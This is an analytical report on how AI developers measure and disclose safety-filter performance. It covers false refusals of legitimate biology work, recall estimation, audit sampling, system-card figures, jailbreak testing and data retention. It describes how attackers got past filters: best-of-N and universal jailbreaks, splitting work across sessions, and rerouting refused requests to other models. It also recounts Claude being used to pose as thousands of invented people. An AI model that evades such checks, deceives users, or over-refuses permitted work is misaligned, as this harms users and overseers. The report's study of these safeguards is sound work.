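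For biology, LatchBio's test is much stronger evidence than individual complaints. The test came after the August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and Fable 5.1 still refused all of LatchBio's long tasks. Anthropic intended most of the refusals on work with dangerous pathogens. But the filter also stopped work with less obvious risk, such as interpreting how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug. It never stopped tasks on zebrafish or mice. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. A biologist could therefore still lose a half-finished analysis after an update that brought only improvement for someone asking about a blood test.

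### A filter that changes between tests

The filter runs on Anthropic's servers, and the company can retrain it or move its threshold at any time without changing the model's name. A tester can specify "Fable 5" but not a version of its filter. For this reason, the report on the 120 questions opens with a warning that its rates may differ if someone measures them again.

The filter may have changed within days of the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on a Wednesday but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. An update most likely explains the change, though asking one question twice can't rule out that the filter behaves inconsistently near its threshold. Other blocks lasted longer. In a late-July PeerRank run described in MemClaw's *Opus 5 won.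 Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), two of Fable 5's four blank answers were still on high-school biology.

The software that runs the model also affects the refusal rate. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code had usually produced more refusals than Pi. Each program adds its own instructions and files, which the filter also reads, so two testers asking the same questions on the same day can get very different rates.

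Repeating a test with the same questions and software removes most of these problems. The 120-question test can be repeated this way because its questions and script were kept. If only 5 of the 15 high-school biology questions had been blocked in a rerun after the August update, chance could not plausibly explain the fall. A fall from 11 to 8 in virology could easily be chance.

### Why outsiders seldom measure missed harms

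Testing for false refusals is easy because anyone can send harmless questions and a script can tell a refusal from an answer. Testing for missed harms requires dangerous questions, and sending them breaks Anthropic's rules and may lose the tester their account. An expert then has to judge whether each answer would help an attacker, ideally by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer. Publishing a method that worked may also teach it to others. Most outsiders who have done this work on Fable were invited specialists, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

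The virology questions in the June test help locate the filter's boundary. If an update stopped the blocks on high-school biology but not those on virology, that would suggest the filter had become better at separating the two. But the virology questions were also harmless exam questions, so they don't show whether a dangerous request gets past the filter.

As a result, almost all public evidence from outsiders concerns one kind of error, the interruption of legitimate requests. If Anthropic switched off its filters, every outside measure of interruptions described here would improve. The 43 blocked questions would get answers, the debugging scores would recover, and the complaints from biologists and security researchers would stop.

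## The search for harms the filter missed

When a filter misses a harmful request, the session looks ordinary in the log. Only the developer can read the session later, and only if the developer kept the text. To estimate recall in live use, the developer has to search the traffic the filter let through, which is nearly all of the traffic.

### Why flagged cases overstate recall

Reviewers usually read the sessions the filter flagged, because harmful sessions are much more common among them. Suppose a filter catches 50 of the 100 harmful sessions in a million, a recall of 50%, as in the bad version of the update described earlier. Reviewers who read every intervention will find only the 50 harmful sessions the filter caught, so recall calculated from these cases is 100%. If outside complaints then reveal five of the misses, the calculated recall drops only to 50 out of 55, or 91%.

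Medical statisticians call this verification bias. If doctors biopsy only the patients who screen positive, nobody discovers the sick patients who tested negative, and the test seems to miss almost no one.

Reading some of the passed sessions helps only if the developer weights the results. Suppose reviewers also read a random 1% of passed sessions and find one that is harmful. Adding it to the 50 catches gives a recall of 98%. But each session in a 1% sample represents 100 sessions, so the better estimate is 100 missed harms and a recall of 50/150, or 33%. This is too low, because the filter actually missed 50 harmful sessions, which makes the true recall 50%. A 1% sample would include half a miss on average, and the reviewers happened to find one. In about 61% of such audits they would find none and estimate recall at 100% again. Weighting removes the bias from the count of missed harms,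 but estimates from a sample this small still vary widely.

### Random audits of passed traffic

The rule used earlier for perfect test scores also gives the sample size for an audit. If a share q of passed sessions contains a missed harm, a random audit needs about 3/q sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 missed harms per million sessions, that is about 60,000 sessions. An audit of 10,000 sessions that finds nothing shows only that the rate is probably below 300 per million.

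| Sessions read | Chance of finding none at 50 misses per million | Chance of finding none at 5 per million | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 95% | 300 per million |
| 60,000 | 5% | 74% | 50 per million |
| 500,000 | Practically zero | 8% | 6 per million |

An audit of 10,000 sessions puts only a very weak limit on how many harmful sessions the filter misses. If the filter catches 95 harmful sessions in a million and misses up to 300, its recall could be as low as 24%. An audit of 60,000 sessions would usually distinguish the good version of the update, which misses 5 sessions per million, from the bad one, which misses 50. At two minutes a session, the larger audit would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and long agent sessions would take far more time.

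Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless session in 10,000 as harmful, an audit of 60,000 sessions will produce six false finds beside three real ones. A second expert can correct these by rereading only nine sessions. A disguised attack that fooled the first reviewer is much harder to find, because it could be any of the other 59,991.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

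A developer can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the sessions that the filter almost stopped. Each find then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated missed harms = sum over harmful sessions found of 1 / (chance that the session was in the sample)

In an invented example, a filter passes a million sessions. Of these, 10,000 scored just below the threshold and contain 40 missed harms, while the other 990,000 contain 10. Reviewers read 5,000 sessions from each group and find about 20 missed harms near the threshold. Because they read half of that group, they double the count, which gives an estimate of 40, give or take 6. If they instead read a simple random sample of 10,000 from the full million, they would find at most one missed harm about nine times out of ten.

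Without the weights, finding 20 missed harms in 10,000 sessions would suggest a rate of 2,000 per million, which is forty times too high.

This design is weak at finding harms in the other 990,000 sessions. Reviewers will probably find nothing in the 5,000 they sample from this group, and that result would still be consistent with almost 600 missed harms. Sessions with a good jailbreak would be in this group, because the jailbreak makes the filter score an attack as clearly harmless. Sampling near the threshold measures how many borderline requests get past the filter, but it is poor at finding attacks that score far below the threshold.

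### A second detector

Another option is to run a different detector on the same traffic and have people check what it flags. Recall then follows from the overlap:

filter's recall ≈ harmful sessions caught by both / harmful sessions caught by the second detector

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the filter catches 50 of 100 harmful sessions and the second detector catches 60. If the two are independent, about 30 sessions will be caught by both, and the formula gives the filter's correct recall of 50%. But if both tend to catch the same obvious requests, the overlap might be 45, and the formula gives 75%.

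A second language model trained on the same policy would probably make the same mistake. A better choice is a signal that doesn't depend on the wording of the request, such as stolen payment cards, known proxy networks or tips from other companies. Anthropic already uses such signals to ban accounts. If it published how often the filter had fired on the accounts it found this way, readers could roughly estimate the filter's recall. The estimate would apply only to people careless enough to be found through those signals.

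### What social media companies sample

Social media companies estimate how much harmful content they miss by sampling what people saw. Meta's prevalence figure for violent content on Facebook, described earlier, was about 0.09% of views in early 2025. YouTube estimates a similar figure, the violative view rate, by having reviewers label a sample of videos drawn from views. When YouTube introduced the measure in April 2021, it put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16–0.18%. Both measures include harmful content that the platform failed to remove, which a count of removals leaves out.

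The method works partly because violations on these platforms are fairly common. At a rate of 0.09%, a sample of 10,000 views contains about nine violations. If a filter misses 50 harms per million sessions, a sample of 10,000 sessions contains an average of 0.5 missed harms.

Weighting by views also makes sense for public posts, which do more harm the more people see them. Weapon instructions can do enormous harm with a single reader, so an average over conversations would need to account for severity. People can report posts they dislike, but someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them has no reason to complain. Reviewing chats also means reading what users thought was private, whereas strangers have already seen public posts.

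### Review across many requests

Some misuse isn't visible in any single session, so even a perfect reviewer of random sessions would miss it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built over 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and nothing inside an exchange revealed the deception, so an auditor who drew one of the roughly 2.36 million messages would probably have labelled it harmless. Reviewing whole accounts works better, although this studio spread its traffic over many throwaway accounts.

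Anthropic's 30-day retention is meant to allow this kind of review. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. The successful request may look harmless on its own, but it stands out beside hundreds of near copies. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. It mainly affected businesses that had zero-retention agreements with Anthropic, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps. By November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos.

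Stored traffic also lets a developer search the past month for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak and count how many the filter missed. Unflagged sessions are deleted after 30 days, so if police find evidence of an attack three months later, the developer can no longer check what its filter did.

Storing conversations doesn't by itself remove verification bias. By default, Anthropic employees can't read the stored conversations, and one exception Anthropic gives as an example is content that its automated systems have flagged. Reviewers who read only flagged content can measure the precision of the automated review. To learn what that review misses, Anthropic would also have to let people read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

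### Cases of real misuse

Developers sometimes publish what their investigators find. Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and what the filters did varied widely from case to case.

| Case | What the filter did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked every related exchange | The platform behind it sent refused requests to a competitor's model |
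| Experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals | Left the researcher only Anthropic's weakest models | Thousands of messages over several weeks, mostly help with data and study design |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let it through as dual-use work aimed at weakening the virus | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Redesign of toxins for a state research programme | Let most of it through, by design | Anthropic banned the accounts for access from an unsupported region |
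| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | A test launch apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why |

Only the rocket case looks like a plain failure to stop prohibited requests. The group hid its purpose and divided the work among sessions. Anthropic has since added filters for explosives and weapons development, which should raise the number of interventions. The poxvirus and toxin cases reflect what the policy covered. Anthropic had designed its biology filter to keep novices from known weapons, and these cases involved new research with plausible medical uses, so even a filter that caught everything the policy prohibited would have let them through.

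Cases like these can also show where people go after a block. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned its accounts in May, the operator returned within days and soon changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. The operator also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Requests sent elsewhere lower the number of interventions on Claude, although the research continues. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, similarly gave up on copying Fable's cyberattack skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The filter protected Fable in that case, but how much harm it prevented depends on how good the alternatives were.

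A developer often sees only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. A request for a friendly message could look harmless to one company even if another saw enough of the conversation to recognise the scam.

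None of this gives a rate of missed harms. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators looked and where they started. The chikungunya investigation began with a request that the filter had blocked, so verification bias affects case reports too. The closest thing to a systematic search in the report covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions or accounts this search covered. Even with that total, the result would not apply to other users, because Anthropic chose the institutions for being suspicious.

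Larger collections have the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved, so the sample leaves out some bans. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also found that more users were asking for help inside networks those users had already broken into.

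Anthropic reports finding no malicious use of Fable or Mythos apart from one case of illicit copying. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two months of the period covered. Attackers may also have avoided Fable, tried and failed to misuse it, or misused it without being detected.

### Objections to keeping the data

A random audit is hard to reconcile with privacy. In the audit of 60,000 sessions, reviewers would read about 59,997 harmless sessions to find three harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses also have legal duties about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and adding a company that stores their data means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues similarly against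 requiring businesses to let an AI provider keep sensitive content.

Another worry is that governments could see the logs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. Its misuse report shows how much logs can reveal. DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its users' requests to Claude, and from these Anthropic could describe a Russian agency's live database credentials and a Chinese police surveillance tool.

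Anthropic replies that checking each request and discarding it immediately can't detect attacks spread over many sessions and accounts. The company also limits who can read the data, logs every access in a form that reviewers can't alter, and does not train new models on the data. These measures reduce the risk of abuse by employees, but they don't help a bank whose rules forbid outsiders from reading the data. Scott DePasquale, who heads a group of security chiefs from large banks, said that eight of its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

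Those talks led to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which went into public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI had previewed its own version in August. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's version with the retention rule Anthropic applied to business customers at the time.

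| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the type and severity |
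| Who can read the content | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it |

Both newer systems still look for patterns across requests, so they answer much of the safety argument for retention. Anthropic's version suits cases where the customer is a victim, such as when someone steals a password or an agent exceeds its instructions. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warning. This is a real concern because the platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations and keeps its real-time filters running, which should reduce the danger. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI at least learns that something happened and can act against the account.

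Neither system helps the developer measure what its filters miss. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero-retention agreements, so it can count interventions, but it can't read the sessions that passed. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses, and the company does not use the stored data to train classifiers. A miss that a customer finds will therefore improve the filter only if the customer reports it.

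A language model could do most of the reading in an audit, which would be less intrusive for users. If it wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, people would read only about 60 harmless sessions out of the 60,000, plus any real misses it found. The developer could test the model by hiding known attacks among the sessions and counting how many it flagged, although this wouldn't show how well it recognises new attacks.

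Customers could also run the audit themselves and report only the totals. If 100 companies each labelled 600 random sessions, the audit would cover 60,000 sessions without Anthropic seeing any of the conversations. The companies' staff would need training in the policy, and some might hesitate to report misuse by colleagues. Employees of large companies are also unlikely to carry out biological attacks, so the result would be weak evidence about anonymous consumer accounts. Anthropic already stores conversations from those accounts and could sample them itself.

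## How OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft report on their filters

OpenAI publishes figures about its filters mainly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its major models. Anthropic usually reports a fall in interventions in its announcements, while OpenAI more often reports recall on labelled examples in its cards. Recall is more informative about safety, but OpenAI has changed what it measures so often that readers can't track the figure from one model to the next.

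### Both kinds of error for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed both recall and precision for the cybersecurity monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier first identifies requests and answers about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether they are dangerous. OpenAI set the threshold of the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and tested the second stage on difficult examples.

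| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI explained that it had favoured recall and that the filter would sometimes stop low-risk work. It is hard to tell from the precision how often this happens, because OpenAI doesn't give the ratio of permitted to dangerous answers in the test. For every 100 dangerous answers, the monitor caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 permitted ones. The false positive rate was therefore 70% if the test contained 400 permitted answers for every 100 dangerous ones, or 10% if it contained 2,800. The test used hard cases, so the rate on ordinary programming would be much lower.

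The test consisted of jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Including the missed jailbreaks is a sensible way to check that OpenAI has fixed known gaps, but it rules out a fair comparison with the earlier version. If half of the dangerous examples were old misses, the earlier version could not score above 50%, even if it caught all the others.

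Low precision can also reduce safety here, because OpenAI uses the monitor's flags to choose accounts for review. OpenAI lists limited precision among the remaining risks because false positives add to the reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers. Axelsson described the same problem in computer intrusion detection.

OpenAI also paid people to look for dangerous content that the second stage let through. In 2,151 hours they submitted 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132 of them as misses. So misses weren't hard to find, but the total can't be turned into a rate because nobody counted how many dangerous requests the testers tried. Unclear rules may explain some of the disputed reports. OpenAI acknowledges that experts can disagree about borderline cases, and it revised the policy after the testing.

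### Why the GPT-5.6 figures can't be compared with these

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with the same two-stage design and a wider policy. OpenAI said the monitor now also restricted large-scale automated vulnerability research and exploit chaining, except for verified security professionals. The card's safeguards section gave neither recall nor precision for the monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports recall again but not precision. The cybersecurity monitor caught 74.9% of dangerous requests and 79.8% of dangerous answers. These figures look like a decline from 77.8% and 88.8% in February.

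But the February figures cover only the second stage, and the July figures cover the whole system, including dangerous content that the first stage never passes on. If the first stage in February caught exactly 90% of dangerous content, the whole system's recall would have been

requests: 0.90 × 77.8% ≈ 70%

answers: 0.90 × 88.8% ≈ 80%

On that assumption, the monitor got better at catching requests and stayed about the same on answers. But the first stage probably caught more than 90% of dangerous content, since a request for an exploit is more obviously about cybersecurity than a question about passwords. The true change could therefore be in either direction. OpenAI had also changed the test examples. The July set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. The policy was also wider, so the two cards can't show whether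 the monitor improved.

The July card does allow a different check, of how well each of the system's two layers catches what the other misses. The monitor can stop an exchange at either the request or the answer. OpenAI gives an overall recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Both are higher than the separate figures for requests and answers, so a catch at either point presumably counts. If all the figures come from the same conversations, the misses are as follows.

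| Share of dangerous cases missed | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| When reading the request | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| When reading the answer | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| At both points, if misses were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| At both points, as reported | 5.2% | 19.4% |

The check on the request catches about half of what the check on the answer misses in biology, but only about 4% in cybersecurity, where it adds almost nothing. Multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates, as if the checks were independent, would give only a quarter of the cybersecurity monitor's actual miss rate.

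The July figures are harder to apply to later releases. In August OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models and referred readers to the July card for their safeguards. In September it referred readers to the same card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models in its next family. But part of the system reads a model's internal activations, and OpenAI has to train that part separately for each model. The recall measured on GPT-5.6 may therefore not hold for GPT-6 Sol, even if the design is the same.

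### "Roughly ten times more"

OpenAI also reports in the July card that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, stop "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. OpenAI presents this rise as a sign of stronger protection, while Anthropic presents falls as a sign of better accuracy. Neither figure shows how many dangerous requests got through.

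Better recall can't explain much of a tenfold rise. A filter that already catches 78% of dangerous requests can catch at most 1.3 times as many. Recall alone could produce a tenfold rise only if the earlier filters had caught under 10% of dangerous requests in live use. The wider policy and a lower threshold are more likely causes, and OpenAI says it deliberately started out strict. More people may also have been trying to misuse the model.

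In an invented example, users send 80 dangerous requests. The old filter blocks 100 requests, of which 40 are dangerous and 60 are permitted. The new filter blocks 1,000, of which 70 are dangerous and 930 are permitted. It is safer because it misses 10 dangerous requests instead of 40, but 870 of the 900 additional blocks are of harmless requests. OpenAI's phrase "potentially harmful" could cover nearly all of these.

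The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes testing documents like this one by whether an outside reader can trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. The tenfold figure fails this test at the first step, because OpenAI doesn't define the activity or say what traffic it measured.

Attack tests in the same card are easier to interpret. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak did not reduce its ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI fixed the gaps. This is good evidence that the fix worked against that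 one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected to find more like them.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the first model the company rated at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI describes its test of the misuse monitor in almost the same words as in July and again reports results for the whole system. A comparison with GPT-5.6 would therefore be more reasonable than the one between February and July, provided the test examples stayed the same.

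The most informative outside figures come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It gave the protected version of Astra one set of biology requests that it thought a model should refuse and one set of benign requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of benign requests | 1% | 4.7% |

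Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but it refused nearly five times as many benign ones. An announcement would have described a clear improvement if it gave only the first row, or a clear decline if it gave only the second. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, as assumed earlier, the change is worthwhile when more than about one biology request in 4,500 is harmful.

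However, the two columns may not measure the same thing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for the assessment. If the 66.2% comes from that assessment, it reflects only the model's trained refusals, and some of the apparent improvement comes from turning the filters on. SecureBio also counted evasive answers as refusals, so even the Astra column combines the filter's effect with the model's own behaviour.

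OpenAI tests those trained refusals separately, with the filters off. The older models' biology scores reappear unchanged in later cards, so the test seems to have stayed the same across three models. GPT-5.5 handled 95.8% of severe requests safely, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3% and Astra 99.8%. The equivalent cybersecurity test also stayed the same from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6, but for Astra OpenAI replaced it with a broader set that includes more realistic tasks for agents.

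The monitor has less to block when the model itself declines more requests. A fall in blocks from GPT-5.6 to Astra could therefore be good news even if the monitor had not become more accurate.

The effect of Astra's safeguards on security professionals can be measured because OpenAI ran the model both with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting reserved for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The standard safeguards therefore stop about 97% of the exploit-writing tasks that the model could otherwise complete. OpenAI intends to block this work, so the figure reflects its policy rather than mistakes by the safeguards.

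OpenAI also gives accounts it considers risky a stricter version of the model, which refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work. One recall figure can't describe all these settings. If OpenAI moved more accounts into the strict group, refusals would rise without any change to the filter.

Astra also has a new monitor for misbehaviour by the model, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. The monitor can pause or end a conversation. To the user, a pause may look much like a misuse block, so a count of interrupted sessions on Astra could include both. The monitor doesn't run on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and for some requests through another it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

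### OpenAI's disclosures side by side

The table shows what OpenAI reported in the safeguards sections of the four cards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it also includes a statement from OpenAI's developer site about how much traffic the company expected to affect. "Undisclosed" means the section gives no figure.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | "Very small portion of traffic" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but ten times more blocked than before | Undisclosed |
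| Unit | Traffic, undefined | None | "Potentially harmful activity", undefined | None |
| False positives | Precision of 37.1% on requests, 24.1% on answers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 4.7% of benign biology requests refused (SecureBio) |
| Recall | 77.8% on requests, 88.8% on answers, second stage only | Undisclosed | 80.6% for cybersecurity, 94.8% for biology, whole system | Reported for the whole system; 82.9% in SecureBio's biology test |
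| Attack tests | 6 universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours | Verified severe jailbreaks blocked at launch | Best automated attack cut from 10% to 0% | New jailbreaks found by OpenAI, then mitigated |
| Outside checks | UK institute: universal jailbreak in about 10 hours | UK institute: universal jailbreak in 6 hours | UK institute: universal jailbreaks in every round | Four private firms: none that met the criteria |

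The testers and the definition of a break both changed, so the apparent shift from steady failure to success in the bottom row isn't a like-for-like comparison. For GPT-5.6, private testers had to find a technique that produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first checked how much forbidden behaviour a technique unlocked and then how much ability the model lost. The safeguards section for Astra also doesn't mention a test by the UK institute, which had broken the three previous versions. Astra may well be much harder to break, as OpenAI's own tests suggest, but without a result from the institute, readers lack the best way to check.

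The amount of searching is also hard to compare. OpenAI reports 700,000 hours of chip time for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for Astra, but the Astra figure covers only part of the work and excludes the computing power the attacking models used.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results and plans for safeguards in safety reports on individual models and summarises them in model cards. The reports are based on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which defines levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The company tests for those levels and prepares safeguards for models that reach them. Readers can learn from the framework when Google thinks a filter is necessary, but not how well the filter works. Kramár and colleagues' research on probes for Gemini covers how well filters work in far more technical depth, but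 a research paper isn't repeated with each release.

In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. The earlier rule for setting a threshold uses an estimate of this kind for the harm from a miss. So even if Google published its threshold, outsiders couldn't calculate whether it was the right one.

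Published figures can also change after a release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may update such cards, for example with new evaluations. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month and listed the changes at the top, including corrected scores on a health benchmark. Anyone who compares two models needs the date of each card as well as its title.

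Meta's Llama Guard models are filters that other companies can download and run. Outsiders don't have to rely on Meta's figures, because they can measure both kinds of error on any labelled examples. The results described earlier ranged from poor to nearly perfect depending on the collection of examples. But Meta can't count interventions across all these copies. Each company that uses one chooses its own threshold and may rewrite the list of forbidden categories.

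Microsoft's filters for models on its Azure cloud service sort text by severity in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and business customers can choose the severity at which the filter blocks. Suppose a children's learning app blocks everything above the lowest level and a crime writers' tool blocks only the highest. An average intervention rate across such customers would mostly reflect Microsoft's mix of customers. Reporting recall and the false positive rate at each severity level would be more useful, because customers could look up the figures for the setting they had chosen.

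### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to publish error rates. Online services that moderate their users' content must publish regular reports on any automated tools they use, with indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these indicators down by language. The Act itself doesn't specify which errors to count. A platform that calculated its error rate from successful appeals would count wrongly removed posts but miss harmful posts that stayed up.

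The reporting duty is a poor fit for chatbots because the Act defines moderation in terms of content that users provide. That might include a prompt, but it hardly covers an answer that the model wrote. A social network that used Llama Guard to screen posts would have to report on the model's accuracy, but a company that used it to screen a chatbot's answers probably wouldn't.

The EU's AI Act directly regulates the most capable models. Companies may sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must describe their safeguards, and how they tested them, in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard but doesn't prescribe an intervention rate, a recall figure or a standard test. The public may get only a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Meta declined to sign the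 code in 2025.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not require them to publish filter statistics. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

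A developer could therefore announce a 60% fall in interventions, never publish how often its filters miss harmful content, and still comply with both the code and SB 53.

### Secrecy and confidential audits

OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details such as "information potentially useful to attackers". This reason is more convincing for some details than for others. The limits that trigger an account review are worth keeping secret, because an attacker who knew that five flags led to a review would stop at four. Publishing a list of what the monitor missed would help attackers even more.

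Attackers can learn much less from an overall recall figure. An attacker who knows that the GPT-5.6 monitor missed 19.4% of the cases in a test still doesn't know which cases it missed, and anyone can learn more by sending a few requests. OpenAI evidently judged the figure safe enough to publish. Recall for narrow subjects is more sensitive, since attackers could use a low figure for one type of toxin to decide where to start.

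Published numbers can also mislead, and they can make developers who test honestly look worse. GPT-5.3-Codex's precision of 24.1% looks poor beside the near-perfect scores that guards get on easy test sets, largely because OpenAI chose difficult cases. If customers or regulators ranked developers by such figures, the simplest way to move up would be to use an easier test. This is a reason to standardise the tests, and a fair objection to demanding numbers before they are standardised.

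Privacy limits what developers can measure. OpenAI partly worked around this for GPT-5.6 by using real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, taken only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It had GPT-5.6 write a new final answer to each conversation and used software to label the results. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 answers would break its harassment rules before any filter acted.

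The same method could supply traffic for the side-by-side comparison of old and new filters described earlier. It would work best for common problems such as harassment. Attackers can opt out of sharing their data, so the sample would provide little information about them. The method also has to stay the same for results to be comparable over time. OpenAI had changed it so much since the previous card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened.

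A confidential audit would avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. The auditor would see the thresholds, the written policy and a sample of the traffic, but would publish only the error rates and their margins of error. The auditor could also keep a secret set of test requests and run it on every new version. Developers couldn't train on that set or swap it for an easier one, so the results would be comparable across models and perhaps across companies.

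OpenAI already shares much of what such an auditor would need. It gave the UK institute the exact wording of its policy, the monitor's written reasoning and its verdicts in real time. The institute used this access to look for jailbreaks, not to estimate how many dangerous requests get through in ordinary use, but the access shows that a company can share these details with an outside body without making them public.

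An audit's findings apply only to the version tested. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, OpenAI updated them and sent the institute a new version to check. That version had a configuration error, so the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. An auditor would need access to the filter that customers use and the right to test it again whenever the developer changes it.
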